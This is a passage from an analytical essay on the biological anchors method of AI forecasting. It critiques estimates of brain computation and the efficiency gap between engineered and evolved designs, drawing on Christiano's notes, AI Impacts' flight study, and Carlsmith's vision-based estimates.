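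Several of Cannell's critics thought the energy question hardly mattered. One pointed out in the same discussion that the electricity for a server using 1,000 times the brain's power would still cost less per hour than the local minimum wage. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, 20 kilowatts costs $1 an hour. Cannell largely agreed, but he noted that robots have to carry their power supply, and that the world's power output of just under 5 terawatts would run only about 250 million such servers. Energy could therefore limit how many machines people run long before it prevents them from building one. In Cotra's forecast, that would slow the fall in the price of computation without changing the multiplier.

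### Hoogland's case that brains are not much more efficient

The AI safety researcher Jesse Hoogland argued in 2022 that brains have little advantage over computers in any way that matters. He complained that people often compare the energy used to train a large model with the power used by a waking brain, although energy and power have different units. A fair comparison looks at the model and the brain at the same stage, either training or running.

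To compare the energy used to run each system, Hoogland assumed the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s and counted all the energy in a normal diet, including what the rest of the body uses. This gave about 1e-13 joules per operation. The supercomputer Fugaku, at 4.5e17 FLOP/s and 30 megawatts, needed almost 500 times as much. Hoogland then included the efficiency of capturing sunlight. Computers can run more or less directly on solar power, while even a vegan who grows their own food captures sunlight 2 to 3 orders of magnitude less efficiently than a solar device does. With that correction, people and computers are about equally efficient.

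A commenter answered that blaming the brain for the gut was no fairer than blaming a processor for its solar panels. Hoogland replied that someone deciding whether to automate a job does need to know what the fuel costs. Fuel costs are relevant when comparing wages, but including them moves the comparison even further from counting a program's operations. His conclusion also no longer depends on the sunlight correction. A Rubin site spends about 1.4e-13 joules per 8-bit operation, close to his figure for a person. Fugaku was a poor choice for the comparison because it wasn't built mainly for the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use.

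Hoogland's comparison of training is much weaker. He treated evolution as the brain's training. He matched GPT-3 to a bee because both perform around 1e12 FLOP/s, and estimated that evolving social insects took between 1e38 and 1e44 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP, so he concluded that evolution was at least 15 orders of magnitude less efficient.

A commenter suggested comparing the training run with one lifetime of learning instead. The brain performs 1e24 FLOP in a lifetime, only about three times GPT-3's total, so almost the entire gap comes from counting evolution. Hoogland replied that Cotra's lifetime anchor was still 4 to 5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. That matches Cotra's corrected median of about 1e28 FLOP, but this median already includes her allowance for the inefficiency of machine learning, so using it for the brain overstates the brain's computation. Even the smaller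 gap is hard to interpret, because GPT-3 couldn't do everything that an adult can.

### One multiplication

Suppose a person takes 100 seconds to multiply two five-digit numbers on paper. At 1e15 FLOP/s and 20 watts, their brain performs 1e17 operations and uses 2,000 joules. The Celeron of 2000 needs one multiplication to solve the same problem. If we allow it 100 operations to cover fetching the numbers and storing the answer, it uses 4 millionths of a joule, at 2.5e7 operations per joule.

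The Celeron uses 2 million times as much energy per operation as the brain, but it needs a million billion times fewer operations, so it finishes the sum on 500 million times less energy. A forecaster who knew only the energy per operation would have wrongly concluded that the brain was more efficient at this task. The multiplier on running compute here is 1e-15, which is about as favourable to the machine as any task could be. Cannell concedes that brain circuits are probably very inefficient at this kind of arithmetic, which there was no selection pressure to improve. Estimates of how many operations a machine needs to see, move or hold a conversation have to come from machines that do those things.

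## Engineered machines compared with evolved organisms

Cotra added two orders of magnitude for the inferiority of human designs, relying mainly on eight pages of informal notes by Paul Christiano. He listed problems that both engineering and evolution have solved, such as filtering blood and detecting light, and estimated how much energy or mass each solution needs for a given level of performance. The engineered solutions were usually worse, but by less than he had first guessed, and he thought the gap was surprisingly consistent.

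The table leaves out his two rows on computer chips, which cover energy per operation and manufacturing. The last column gives the results of his calculations, which don't always match the summary at the top of his notes.

| Machine | Natural counterpart | Measure | Christiano's summary (OOM) | His working (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy use | 3 worse | 2 to 3 worse |
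| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy use | 1 to 2 worse | 1 to 2 worse |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Share of sunlight converted | 1 better | "A little bit" better |
| Solar panel | Water plant | Time to repay the energy spent making it | 4 worse | 4 worse |
| Plant turning electricity into liquefied gas | Liver turning sugar into fat | Time to repay the energy spent making it | 2 worse | 3 worse |
| Photodetector | Eye | Overall performance for a given power | 3 to 4 worse | About 3 worse |
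| Locomotion | Moving animals | Energy use | 2 worse | No calculation |

Christiano concludes that machines typically need 2 to 3 OOM more energy or mass than their biological analogues, and that manufacturing costs differ by a further 2 to 4 OOM. Cotra read the same notes as slightly more favorable to machines, with a gap of 1 to 3 OOM for operation and 3 to 5 OOM for manufacture.

For locomotion, Christiano only lists things he would like to look at, including a robot arm that weighs 20 kilograms and lifts 5, and a human arm that weighs 4 kilograms and lifts 20. The human arm lifts 20 times as much relative to its weight, but Christiano says there are better measures, and he doesn't connect this one to the 2 orders of magnitude in his summary.

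### A kidney and a leaf

A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts, and a patient needs it for about ten hours a week, or 6% of the time. Christiano puts its average draw over the week at 170 watts, near the top of the range those figures imply. He had no number for the kidneys' power use, so he guessed half a watt, because the body uses about 80 watts and the kidneys are about 0.5% of its mass. By these estimates, the machine uses 340 times as much energy as the kidneys, a difference of about 2.5 orders of magnitude, which his summary rounds up to 3.

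Other figures in the same notes show that weight is a poor guide to an organ's energy use. The heart weighs about as much as two kidneys, so the same rule would give it 0.4 watts, but Christiano puts it at 2.5. For the brain, the rule gives about 2 watts instead of 20. If the kidneys use as much energy as the heart, the dialysis gap falls to about 70-fold, or less than 2 OOM. The calculation also errs in the other direction by assuming that ten hours of dialysis a week fully replaces kidneys, which work day and night.

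The manufacturing estimate is rougher still. A dialysis machine costs about $15,000 and can serve 15 patients in turn, so each patient's share is $1,000. Christiano converts this to energy at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, which gives 20,000 kilowatt-hours. He puts the energy content of a 150-gram kidney at about 0.2 kilowatt-hours, using a figure for liver, so the gap is 5 OOM. He lowers it to 4 because part of the price pays for licensing and because he thinks the dialysis industry is unusually inefficient. He doesn't make this correction for any other machine.

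For solar power, Christiano assumes a price of about $1 per watt for a large installation. A dollar buys 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which a one-watt panel needs 20,000 hours of full sun to produce. At five hours of strong sun a day, the panel takes 4,000 days, or 11 years, to pay for itself. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day, which Christiano treats as the equivalent of the panel's payback time. The panel therefore takes about 8,000 times as long, a difference of nearly 4 orders of magnitude. He warns that energy may not be a coherent common measure for this comparison.

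Christiano also compares the manufacture of solar panels and leaves directly. Ten square metres of panels produce about 2 kilowatts and cost $2,000, equivalent to 40,000 kilowatt-hours. He puts the same area of leaf at 40 grams, containing 0.01 kilowatt-hours, which makes the gap more than 6 orders of magnitude. But he had earlier put rice leaves at 20 to 50 grams per square metre, so ten square metres should weigh 200 to 500 grams. A leaf that took so little energy to make would also recover that energy in about a minute, hundreds of times faster than any real plant doubles. Christiano noticed this second problem and wrote that he had little confidence in his manufacturing estimates.

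Some of these errors hardly matter. He converts the $15 price of a phone camera to 600 kilowatt-hours when his own rate gives 300, but a factor of two is small compared with the gap of about six orders of magnitude he finds between the camera and an eye. The half-watt figure for the kidney is a more serious error because he had no measurement to start from.

### How the first machines compared

The machines in the survey are mostly mature products, while a transformative model would be the first of its kind. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, planned to examine how efficient the first machines to match evolution were. Its *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists 32 candidate problems, from swimming to stickiness. The page has no results, but the group did complete a study of flight.

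AI Impacts (2020) compared two animals with ten aircraft by distance flown per unit of energy, and by that distance multiplied by the flier's weight. The second measure accounts for the load a heavy aircraft moves.

| Flier | Weight × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065 to 0.36 | 100,000 to 600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4 to 3 | 240 |
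| Wright Flyer (1903) | 0.022 to 0.061 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Wright Model B (1910) | 0.036 to 0.12 | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| Spirit of Butt's Farm (model aircraft) | 0.086 to 0.16 | 32 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Wright Flyer* estimates how efficiently the first aeroplane used energy. On one of its early flights, the Flyer covered 852 feet in 59 seconds, or 4.4 metres a second. A 1904 newspaper article reported that it burned a little less than ten pounds of petrol an hour, which is about 55 kilojoules a second. AI Impacts checked this against the engine's power, 8.25 to 16 horsepower, and an assumed fuel efficiency of 24.5%, which gave 25 to 49 kilojoules a second. Dividing the speed by the full range of 25 to 55 kilojoules a second gives 0.08 to 0.18 metres per kilojoule. The aircraft weighed between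 274 and 338 kilograms depending on its load, which gives the figure in the other column.

*Energy efficiency of Wright model B* (Fernandez, 2020) analyzes the first Wright design built in quantity. It uses a cruising speed of 40 miles an hour and a 35-horsepower engine, and assumes a fuel efficiency of 15% to 30% because Fernandez found no data on it. The Model B's central estimate for weight times distance per unit of energy is nearly twice the Flyer's, but the two ranges overlap.

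By central estimates of weight times distance, the albatross was about 50 times as efficient as the Flyer and 30 times as efficient as the Model B, a gap of roughly 1.5 orders of magnitude. The butterfly was only five times as efficient as the Flyer. By this measure, the first aeroplane came closer to the efficiency of evolved organisms than most of the mature machines in Christiano's table did.

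Measured by distance alone, though, the butterfly beats the Flyer by a factor of almost 3 million. Nearly all of that difference comes from weight. AI Impacts' two figures for the butterfly imply that it weighs about half a gram, which makes the Flyer about 500,000 times as heavy. Only the remaining factor of five reflects how well each of them flies.

AI Impacts announced the finished study in *flights of wonder*, which summed up the result as "Evolution mostly won". In 2022 the group added the Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone. It beats the albatross by nearly two orders of magnitude on weight times distance per joule, and AI Impacts now concludes that engineers win on that measure and animals on the other. The new conclusion depends on the group's decision not to count energy that fliers took from wind or sunlight along the way. In level flight, even with a perfect engine, the score in kg·m/J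 can't exceed the ratio of lift to drag divided by 9.8. If sunlight were counted, the Zephyr would need a ratio of about 1,100 to reach its score, and the best gliders stay well below 100. The rule also helps both animals, since they use air currents to fly further.

Christiano's historical notes suggest that some other early machines were much further behind. According to an informal blog post he cites, solar panels became practical in the 1960s at about 100 times today's price. By his method, such a panel would have taken over 1,000 years to pay for itself, about 6 OOM worse than a water plant, but people still found uses for solar panels. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* argues more generally that simple, inefficient designs can work well enough for human purposes.

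Cameras improved quickly too. A one-megapixel digital camera cost $10,000 in 1991, and Christiano estimates that it was about 4 OOM behind a modern camera in performance for the price. He guesses that performance alone was only 1 to 2 OOM behind by the early 1990s. Adding his present-day gap of 3 OOM between cameras and the eye puts early digital cameras 4 to 5 OOM behind the eye, not counting manufacturing cost. Dialysis became reasonably economical in the 1960s, but he has no efficiency figures for those machines and says he doesn't trust his ability to estimate how cost-effective artificial organs were at different times.

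### Which machines, and which measure

Christiano wanted a more representative sample, though he admitted it was hard to say what that would mean. The flight study illustrates how much the choice of examples can matter. It began with the 747, the albatross and the butterfly, and added unusually efficient aircraft only after those three had scored surprisingly alike. The additions were a pedal-powered aircraft that had crossed the English Channel and a model that had crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. The study describes its result as weak evidence, partly because evolution and engineers were both optimizing for other things as well, since an albatross's body, for example, has to do much more than fly.

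The survey also leaves out most organs. Christiano thinks an artificial organ two orders of magnitude less efficient than the natural one would often be useless as an implant, so nobody invests in developing one. Some of the liver's functions are too poorly understood to copy, and he worries that this may be especially true of the hardest things biology does. To him, an artificial small intestine that works inside the body also seems very difficult to make, and an artificial reproductive system even harder.

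These omissions make engineers look better than they are and may also explain some of the consistency that surprised Christiano. If inventors abandon artificial organs with gaps much above 2 OOM, the ones that remain will have similar gaps regardless of the underlying pattern. A computer program doesn't have to fit inside a patient, so it could be useful with a far larger gap. The missing organs are a reason to take seriously Cotra's 10% chance that every anchor is too low, but we can't derive a better estimate from them.

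Other omissions from Christiano's table make engineers look worse. Machines easily outdo animals at travelling quickly, lifting heavy things and building tall structures. All three are on AI Impacts' list of candidate problems, but none is in the table.

The gap between machines and organisms depends even more on the measure than on the machine. Solar panels are slightly better than leaves at converting sunlight, but they are about 50 times heavier for the same area by Christiano's reckoning, take 4 orders of magnitude longer to capture as much energy as went into making them, and are perhaps 6 orders of magnitude more expensive to make. Physical limits partly explain why these gaps differ so much. His panels convert about a fifth of full sunlight, so nothing could convert more than five times as much. Lift and drag set a similar limit on weight times distance in flight. Manufacturing cost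 has no limit close to what engineers now achieve, and the gaps in cost are enormous.

The eye is hard to compare with a camera because it may not be able to achieve its best sharpness, speed and night vision all at once. Christiano used a published comparison that assumes it can. The most balanced camera in it, a 2003 model, used about 10 times as much power as the eye, with a tenth of the eye's resolution in time and a hundredth of its precision. Multiplying these differences gives a gap of 4 to 5 OOM. Christiano used his judgement to cut this to 3 or 4 OOM to allow for the eye's possible trade-offs.

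### Whether the gap stays constant

One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, which Yudkowsky posted in December 2025, found the survey the most worrying part of the biological anchors method. The method requires the gap between natural and artificial designs at a given date to be about the same in different fields, and the commenter thought eight pages of notes were very little support for such a surprising claim. The commenter still supported the method, considering it a poor way to predict AI timelines but better than all the others.

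The commenter asked for a procedure others could repeat, more precise estimates and more examples. The commenter also asked why the gap should apply to the size of a network rather than to the computation used to train it, and wanted the comparison repeated for machines from 2000 or 1950, because a constant gap implies that different technologies improve at similar rates.

A rough version of that last check, using Christiano's notes and the flight data, counts against the claim. Christiano estimates that chips gained about 3 OOM in energy efficiency in less than twenty years after 2000. Aircraft took most of a century, from the Wright Flyer to the 747-400, to gain a little over 1 OOM on weight times distance. Solar panels took about fifty years to become 100 times cheaper. Gaps that close at such different speeds can't stay equal, so if they were similar when Christiano wrote his notes, they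 must have been quite different in 1960. Scott Alexander noticed this problem in *Biological Anchors*, pointing out that solar power used to be several OOM further behind nature and might overtake it within decades. He still found the table useful because it suggested that nature's advantage is usually no more than a few OOM.

The critical commenter also sketched a theory that could justify a constant gap. Suppose evolution and human engineers have each explored only a fraction of the possible designs, and both are far from the best one. Their relative performance might then depend mostly on how thoroughly each has searched, whatever the problem. This would explain a constant gap on measures that both were trying to improve. The theory doesn't apply to measures with a nearby physical limit, such as the efficiency of converting sunlight. It also assumes that engineers at a given date search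 equally well in every field, which is hard to believe for fields as different as heart surgery and chip design.

The commenter said Open Philanthropy hadn't done this work because it would have taken a lot of effort from people who had better things to do. Another participant replied that even the best argument should hardly change anyone's mind if it is a "kinda crazy" one, since it amounts to spelling out one unlikely hypothesis in detail. The first commenter agreed as a general rule but thought the method had a medium probability of being a good framework, with many of its details likely to change. That may be a fair defence of the framework, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of the engineering gap, which is one of those details.

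### From energy to algorithms

Even good measurements for kidneys and cameras would show a difference in energy or mass between evolved and engineered designs, but Cotra needed the difference in the number of operations a program performs.

David Schneider-Joseph raised a related objection in early 2026, which Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422* because it was new to him. Schneider-Joseph gives Cotra's estimate as about 2.5 OOM worse than the brain, plus or minus 1. He says most of the comparisons behind it had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. That isn't quite right, since the chip comparison alone would have moved by about 3 OOM, but it would have moved because chips improved. If researchers had discovered a much better way to train networks in 2019, nothing in the survey would have changed.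 This matters because Cotra's multiplier is meant to describe 2020 in particular.

Some of Cotra's evidence depended on the algorithms of the time. She compared programs with animals of similar computing capacity, and judged DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program about as impressive as a honeybee. Alexander said he had no idea what the comparison meant, given how little the two have in common.

Yudkowsky's more basic objection, quoted in *Biological Anchors*, is that we know little about how brains and machines each use computation, and this ignorance is no reason to expect them to need similar amounts. He draws an analogy with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways.

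Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if watts had the right track record. AI would have to improve steadily as its useful power consumption rose, show insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power, and start to succeed at vision and speech as it came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power. There would also have to be no better measure. He thinks computation meets these conditions. This is a reasonable answer to the comparison with watts, and it supports using the brain's operations as a starting point. It doesn't support the survey, because a link between computation and ability gives no reason to expect the ratio of operations between AI and a brain to resemble the ratio of joules between a dialysis machine and a kidney.

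Whether the gap carries over to algorithms depends on its cause. Cotra explained it to Filan by saying that evolution had far longer to search, which could apply to algorithms as well as cameras. Christiano suggests another cause in his notes. Making ordinary materials takes about 1 to 20 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, not far above the roughly 1 kilowatt-hour per kilogram that he estimates for body tissue. Engineers fall furthest behind when they have to assemble complicated structures at the scale of a cell, which bodies do with very little energy. Programmers don't have this problem, because software can connect a million artificial neurons in any pattern without anyone physically building the connections. If fabrication difficulties cause most of the gap in physical devices, the gap for algorithms should be smaller.

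The manufacturing gap, which Cotra uses as one guide to training compute, is even harder to apply to machine learning. Every solar panel costs money to make, but a developer who has trained a model can copy it for almost nothing. In that respect, training is more like designing the first panel than making another one, and Christiano's survey has no figures for the cost of design.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* explains why rough inputs are sometimes acceptable. If an estimate multiplies five numbers and each is off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of about 4.6. If one of the five has no connection with reality, the result is unreliable even if the other four are good estimates. The errors in Christiano's arithmetic for hearts and solar panels are mostly tolerable, but the assumption that algorithms show the same gap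 could be wrong by any amount.

### The range the survey supports

Six of Christiano's nine rows, including one for chips, compare performance in operation, and they range from 1 order of magnitude (OOM) better than nature to 4 OOM worse. The median is just under 2 OOM worse. Lowering the dialysis figure to 2, or dropping the locomotion row, which has no calculation behind it, changes the median by less than half an OOM. So Cotra's 2 OOM is a fair summary of how the devices in the survey compare with their natural counterparts.

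For algorithms, the survey supports no estimate narrower than its full range, from 1 OOM better to 4 OOM worse. The estimate of 2.5 plus or minus 1 that Schneider-Joseph attributes to Cotra is much too precise. Her range for the whole multiplier, 0.01 to 10,000, is more defensible. Adding back the 1 OOM she subtracted for a machine's lesser abilities gives an engineering gap of between 1 OOM better and 5 OOM worse. Her central value depends on the analogy between algorithms and physical devices. Someone who thinks the gap comes mainly from the difficulty of building small, complicated things could accept every row of Christiano's table and still expect a program to need no more operations than a brain.

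## Image recognition networks and the visual cortex

Image recognition allows a more direct comparison than kidneys or cameras do, because researchers can count the operations a network performs on a picture. It is much harder to determine how much computation the brain uses on the same picture.

Carlsmith tried to use such networks to estimate the computation of the whole brain, an approach he calls the functional method. It takes a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, measures the machine's computation, and divides by that part's share of the brain. If a machine did the work of 1% of the brain at 1e12 FLOP/s, the whole brain's work would take about 1e14. For vision, the calculation is:

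Whole-brain FLOP/s = (FLOP per image × images per second × allowance for what the network can't do) ÷ share of the brain doing the task

### The visual cortex, factor by factor

For the machine side of the comparison, Carlsmith chose EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of a benchmark called ImageNet. The correct label is among its top five guesses about 95% of the time. A person who labelled 1,500 of the benchmark's pictures scored 94.9% on the same measure. The network uses about 1e9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network needs about 1e10 FLOP/s to match their speed.

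The brain's side is less certain. The primary visual cortex (V1), where the cortex begins to process signals from the eyes, has about 3e8 neurons according to a 1995 estimate. Later counts in chimpanzees suggest that the human figure could be up to ten times higher, so V1 has between 0.3% and 3% of the brain's neurons. Carlsmith guesses that the visual cortex as a whole has 1% to 10%. His guesses for how much capacity goes to classifying images range from 1% of V1 to 10% of the whole visual cortex.

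The allowance covers the ways the network falls short of a person. Carlsmith's lowest value, 10, reflects resolution, since the network takes in about 150,000 numbers while roughly a million cells carry signals out of the retina. His middle value, 100, is the extra computation used by BiT-L, a larger network that performs better on unfamiliar photographs. For the highest value he added another factor of 10, which he says he pulled "out of thin air".

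| Case | Share of visual cortex credited with the task | Share of whole brain | Allowance | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3e16 to 3e17 |

The results span about 4.5 orders of magnitude (OOM). The allowance contributes the most, 2 OOM, though its top value has almost no support. The share of visual cortex credited with the task contributes 1.5, and the neuron counts contribute 1. The two measured factors, FLOP per image and images per second, add nothing to the spread because Carlsmith held them fixed. Varying them could have added a lot. For example, EfficientDet-D7, which also locates each object in a picture, uses 300 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2.

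The share credited to the task may not be a meaningful quantity. Carlsmith compares estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It isn't clear that any answer would be right, even a lower bound such as "at least a millionth".

Some evidence supports comparing these networks with the cortex. Units in their early layers respond to edges and lines, as neurons in V1 do, and researchers have used networks to design pictures that drive neurons in a later visual area, V4, beyond their normal firing rates. Recordings from 307 neurons in monkeys' V1 also allow a rough estimate of the share of V1's activity that networks can predict. In about half of the neurons, the picture on display explained a usable part of the variation in firing, averaging 28%, and networks trained to recognise objects could predict about half of that part. Multiplying the three figures gives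 7%. Carlsmith mentions this figure but doesn't build his estimate on it. With his middle allowance of 100, it would put the whole brain at 5e14 to 5e15 FLOP/s, slightly below his middle case.

That calculation makes the big assumption that predicting a neuron's activity is equivalent to doing its work. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted, warned that even a trivial observation about a computer could explain half the variation in its transistors' activity.

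A blog post, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, applies the same method with fewer adjustments. It compares the whole of V1, at 0.3% of the brain's neurons, with CoAtNet-7, a much larger classifier using 2.6e12 FLOP per image. At ten images a second, this implies 8e15 FLOP/s for the brain. The result is within Carlsmith's middle range, but only because its assumptions offset one another. CoAtNet-7 uses 2,600 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2, which raises the estimate, but the post also lowers it by assuming that all of V1 is used for classification and making no allowance for the network's shortcomings. With EfficientNet-B2, the same calculation would give 3e12 FLOP/s. The post's author realised after collecting most of the figures that V1 does far more than classify still pictures, and conceded that the comparison wasn't valid.

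Estimates based on other senses and skills tend to be lower. Carlsmith lists three. Eric Drexler estimated 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain from speech recognition and 1e13 from translation, and Kurzweil estimated 1e14 from locating sounds. All three rest on guesses about how much of the brain does the task, and Carlsmith didn't check them.

### The retina

Scientists understand the retina much better than the cortex, so its work should be easier to compare with a machine's. Moravec treated the retina as detecting edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, each detection took about 100 calculations. About a million ganglion cells carry the retina's output to the brain, and he assumed ten detections per second for each cell, which gives 1e9 calculations per second for the whole retina.

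Carlsmith also used two deep networks that researchers had trained to predict when ganglion cells would fire in response to natural scenes. The first predicted the firing of salamander cells with a three-layer convolutional network, a type that applies the same small filters across a whole image. It would need at least about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell, or 1e13 for a million cells. The second predicted the firing of primate cells and feeds its earlier activity back in as input. It would need about 1e8 FLOP/s per cell, or 1e14 for the retina.

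To get from the retina to the brain, Carlsmith multiplied by how much larger the brain is, which depends on what one measures.

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 1e9 | From the salamander network's 1e13 | From the primate network's 1e14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
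| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |

Moravec's figure therefore scales to between 1e12 and 1e15 FLOP/s, and the figures for the two networks scale to between 1e16 and 1e20 FLOP/s. The estimates for the retina already differ by 4 to 5 orders of magnitude, so no choice of scaling factor can close the gap.

Most of the gap probably comes from a difference in the task. Moravec asked how much compute it takes to extract useful information from an image, while the networks reproduce the firing of particular cells, which can take far more compute than doing the job those cells do. Carlsmith gives the example of the V100 graphics processor, which has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks 1e9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip and assumed one operation per transistor per tick would estimate 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip delivers 1e14, so the estimate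 would be too high by a factor of 200,000, or slightly more than 5 OOM.

The estimates of compute per cell also depend on how many cells can share one network. The salamander network uses about 2e10 FLOP/s to predict a single cell, but only 2.24e10 to predict 2,500 of them, because nearly all the computation happens in layers that every cell shares. The assumption about sharing can therefore change the compute per cell by a factor of about 2,000. For the primate network, Carlsmith assumed that each cell needed its own network. No one had shown that the networks had to be that large, either.

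Moravec's figure is incomplete, because the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and signals when something expected fails to appear. But Carlsmith was surprised by the idea that such functions could multiply the computation required by 10,000 or more. EfficientNet-B2 somewhat supports his doubt. Run ten times a second, it uses half the computation of the salamander network, takes in 60 times as many input values, and both detects edges and classifies the object.

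The retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. It changes less with experience, has fewer connections, and sends signals mostly in one direction. Moravec argued that it might do more computation for its size than the average piece of brain, since vision matters so much to survival. If so, scaling up from the retina by mass would overestimate the brain's computation.

### Turning the estimate round

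Estimating the efficiency multiplier requires the opposite calculation, which starts by assuming that the synapse-based figure of 1e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain is right. The visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so it would account for 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. In Carlsmith's middle case, 1% of that, or 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP/s, goes to classification. EfficientNet-B2 uses 1e10 FLOP/s, so it looks 10 to 100 times as efficient as the cortex.

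But this ignores the network's shortcomings. With the middle allowance of 100 for these, a human-level classifier would use 1e12 FLOP/s, which is between one and ten times as much as the cortex. In the low case, the machine is 10 to 100 times as efficient as the cortex even after the allowance, and in the high case it is 30 to 300 times less efficient. The engineering gap for vision could therefore range from 2 OOM in the machine's favour to 2.5 OOM against it. That range includes Cotra's net multiplier of 10, or 1 OOM against the machine, and the 2 OOM she allowed for the inferiority of human designs alone. The synapse-based estimate is also uncertain by 2 OOM in each direction, which widens the range further.

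This comparison requires a brain estimate that doesn't come from the network being judged. If a forecaster scales EfficientNet-B2 up to a whole-brain estimate and then uses that estimate to judge EfficientNet-B2's efficiency, the ratio is always exactly 1, whatever the facts about brains and however good the algorithm. ResNet-152, an older and no more accurate classifier, uses about ten times as much computation per picture. Using it in the functional method would have produced a brain estimate about ten times higher, but the same conclusion that machines are exactly as efficient as brains.

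Carlsmith's synapse count avoids most of this circularity because it depends on anatomy and firing rates. But he also took the visual cortex figures as weak evidence that his range of 1e13 to 1e17 wasn't much too low, so a small part of his confidence in the number now used to judge classifiers came from classifiers themselves.

The machine looks less efficient when compared on training. According to *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, CoAtNet-7 took 2e23 FLOP to train. On the central brain estimate, V1 performs about 2e21 operations in the first 18 years of life, a hundredth as many. If the whole visual cortex is the fairer comparison, the network used 3 to 35 times as many operations as the brain. Cotra multiplies lifetime computation by 1,000. This one example suggests a smaller multiplier, although the network learned a much narrower skill than seeing.

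### Whether the tasks match

All of these ratios depend on the assumption that the network and some part of the cortex do the same job. Kate Storrs, a vision scientist, told Carlsmith that naming the main object in an image is a tiny portion of what the visual system does. It also has to represent a three-dimensional space that a person can move through and the objects in it that they can use. Even V1 does more than analyse images. In mice, its activity reflects how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze. In people, V1 fills in the missing steps of an interrupted motion. Its neurons also keep learning, while a typical classifier stays fixed once trained.

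The comparison is also difficult because the brain has no fixed number of operations per image. A picture passes through a classifier like EfficientNet-B2 once, from the first layer to the last. Signals in the cortex also travel backwards and sideways, so the same neurons can work on a picture repeatedly (recurrent processing). At ten pictures a second, the visual cortex can perform 1e12 to 1e13 operations on each, on the central brain estimate. If a person looks at a difficult picture for 2.5 seconds, it can perform 25 times as many. Carlsmith's rate of ten a second suits easy pictures, and he notes that people take much longer than a tenth of a second to assign ImageNet labels.

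Early comparisons kept the viewing time short. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people pictures for 200 milliseconds, each followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing. Their data, which *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) reuses, includes about 83,000 human trials and twelve kinds of distortion, such as added noise, reduced contrast and rotation. The networks beat people by more than five percentage points on clean pictures, but people generally did better on distorted ones. Classifiers' scores also fell by 40 to 45 percentage points on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to remove the regularities of standard collections. By 2020 one of the BiT networks had reached 80% on ObjectNet when allowed five guesses per picture. Carlsmith still found people's advantages more impressive than the machines'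 that year.

One explanation for the networks' failures was that many relied more on texture than on shape. A network could recognise a cat by its fur and ignore its outline, so it could fail when the fur looked different. This matters for efficiency estimates because a shortcut that works only on clean photographs may need far fewer operations than real recognition.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models now match or beat the best human observers on distorted images. Modern networks train on huge collections of web images, which already contain blur, noise and compression errors, so success on the older tests might only show that a network had been trained on those distortions. The researchers therefore invented six stranger ones, including one that rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures and one that breaks it into bent vertical lines that destroy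 its texture. They tested 58 models, and 19 people who completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory. The people had 2.5 seconds to view each picture and two more to choose among 16 categories, with a cash bonus for doing well.

This weakens the argument that networks succeed only through shortcuts, though people can do far more with their eyes than choose among 16 categories. It doesn't justify lowering Carlsmith's allowance to 1, because robustness has usually come with larger networks. BiT-L used 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2, and a network of CoAtNet-7's size would exceed even his highest allowance.

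People also keep an advantage under some conditions. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used an older set of human results to sort 65 combinations of distortion and severity by how difficult they were for people. Models were typically more accurate than people on the easiest images, but people were often more accurate on severely blurred images. Xu and colleagues also checked whether people and models got the same images wrong. Models that learn from images and text together were the most consistently humanlike, but no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another.

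A network that makes different mistakes from people can still be equally able, and Carlsmith counts a model as human-level on performance alone. But the different mistakes make it harder to claim that the network does a definite fraction of the cortex's work, a claim the functional method depends on. The newer results therefore help estimate the allowance for the network's failures, but the share of cortex remains as uncertain as before.

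### Bees and small networks

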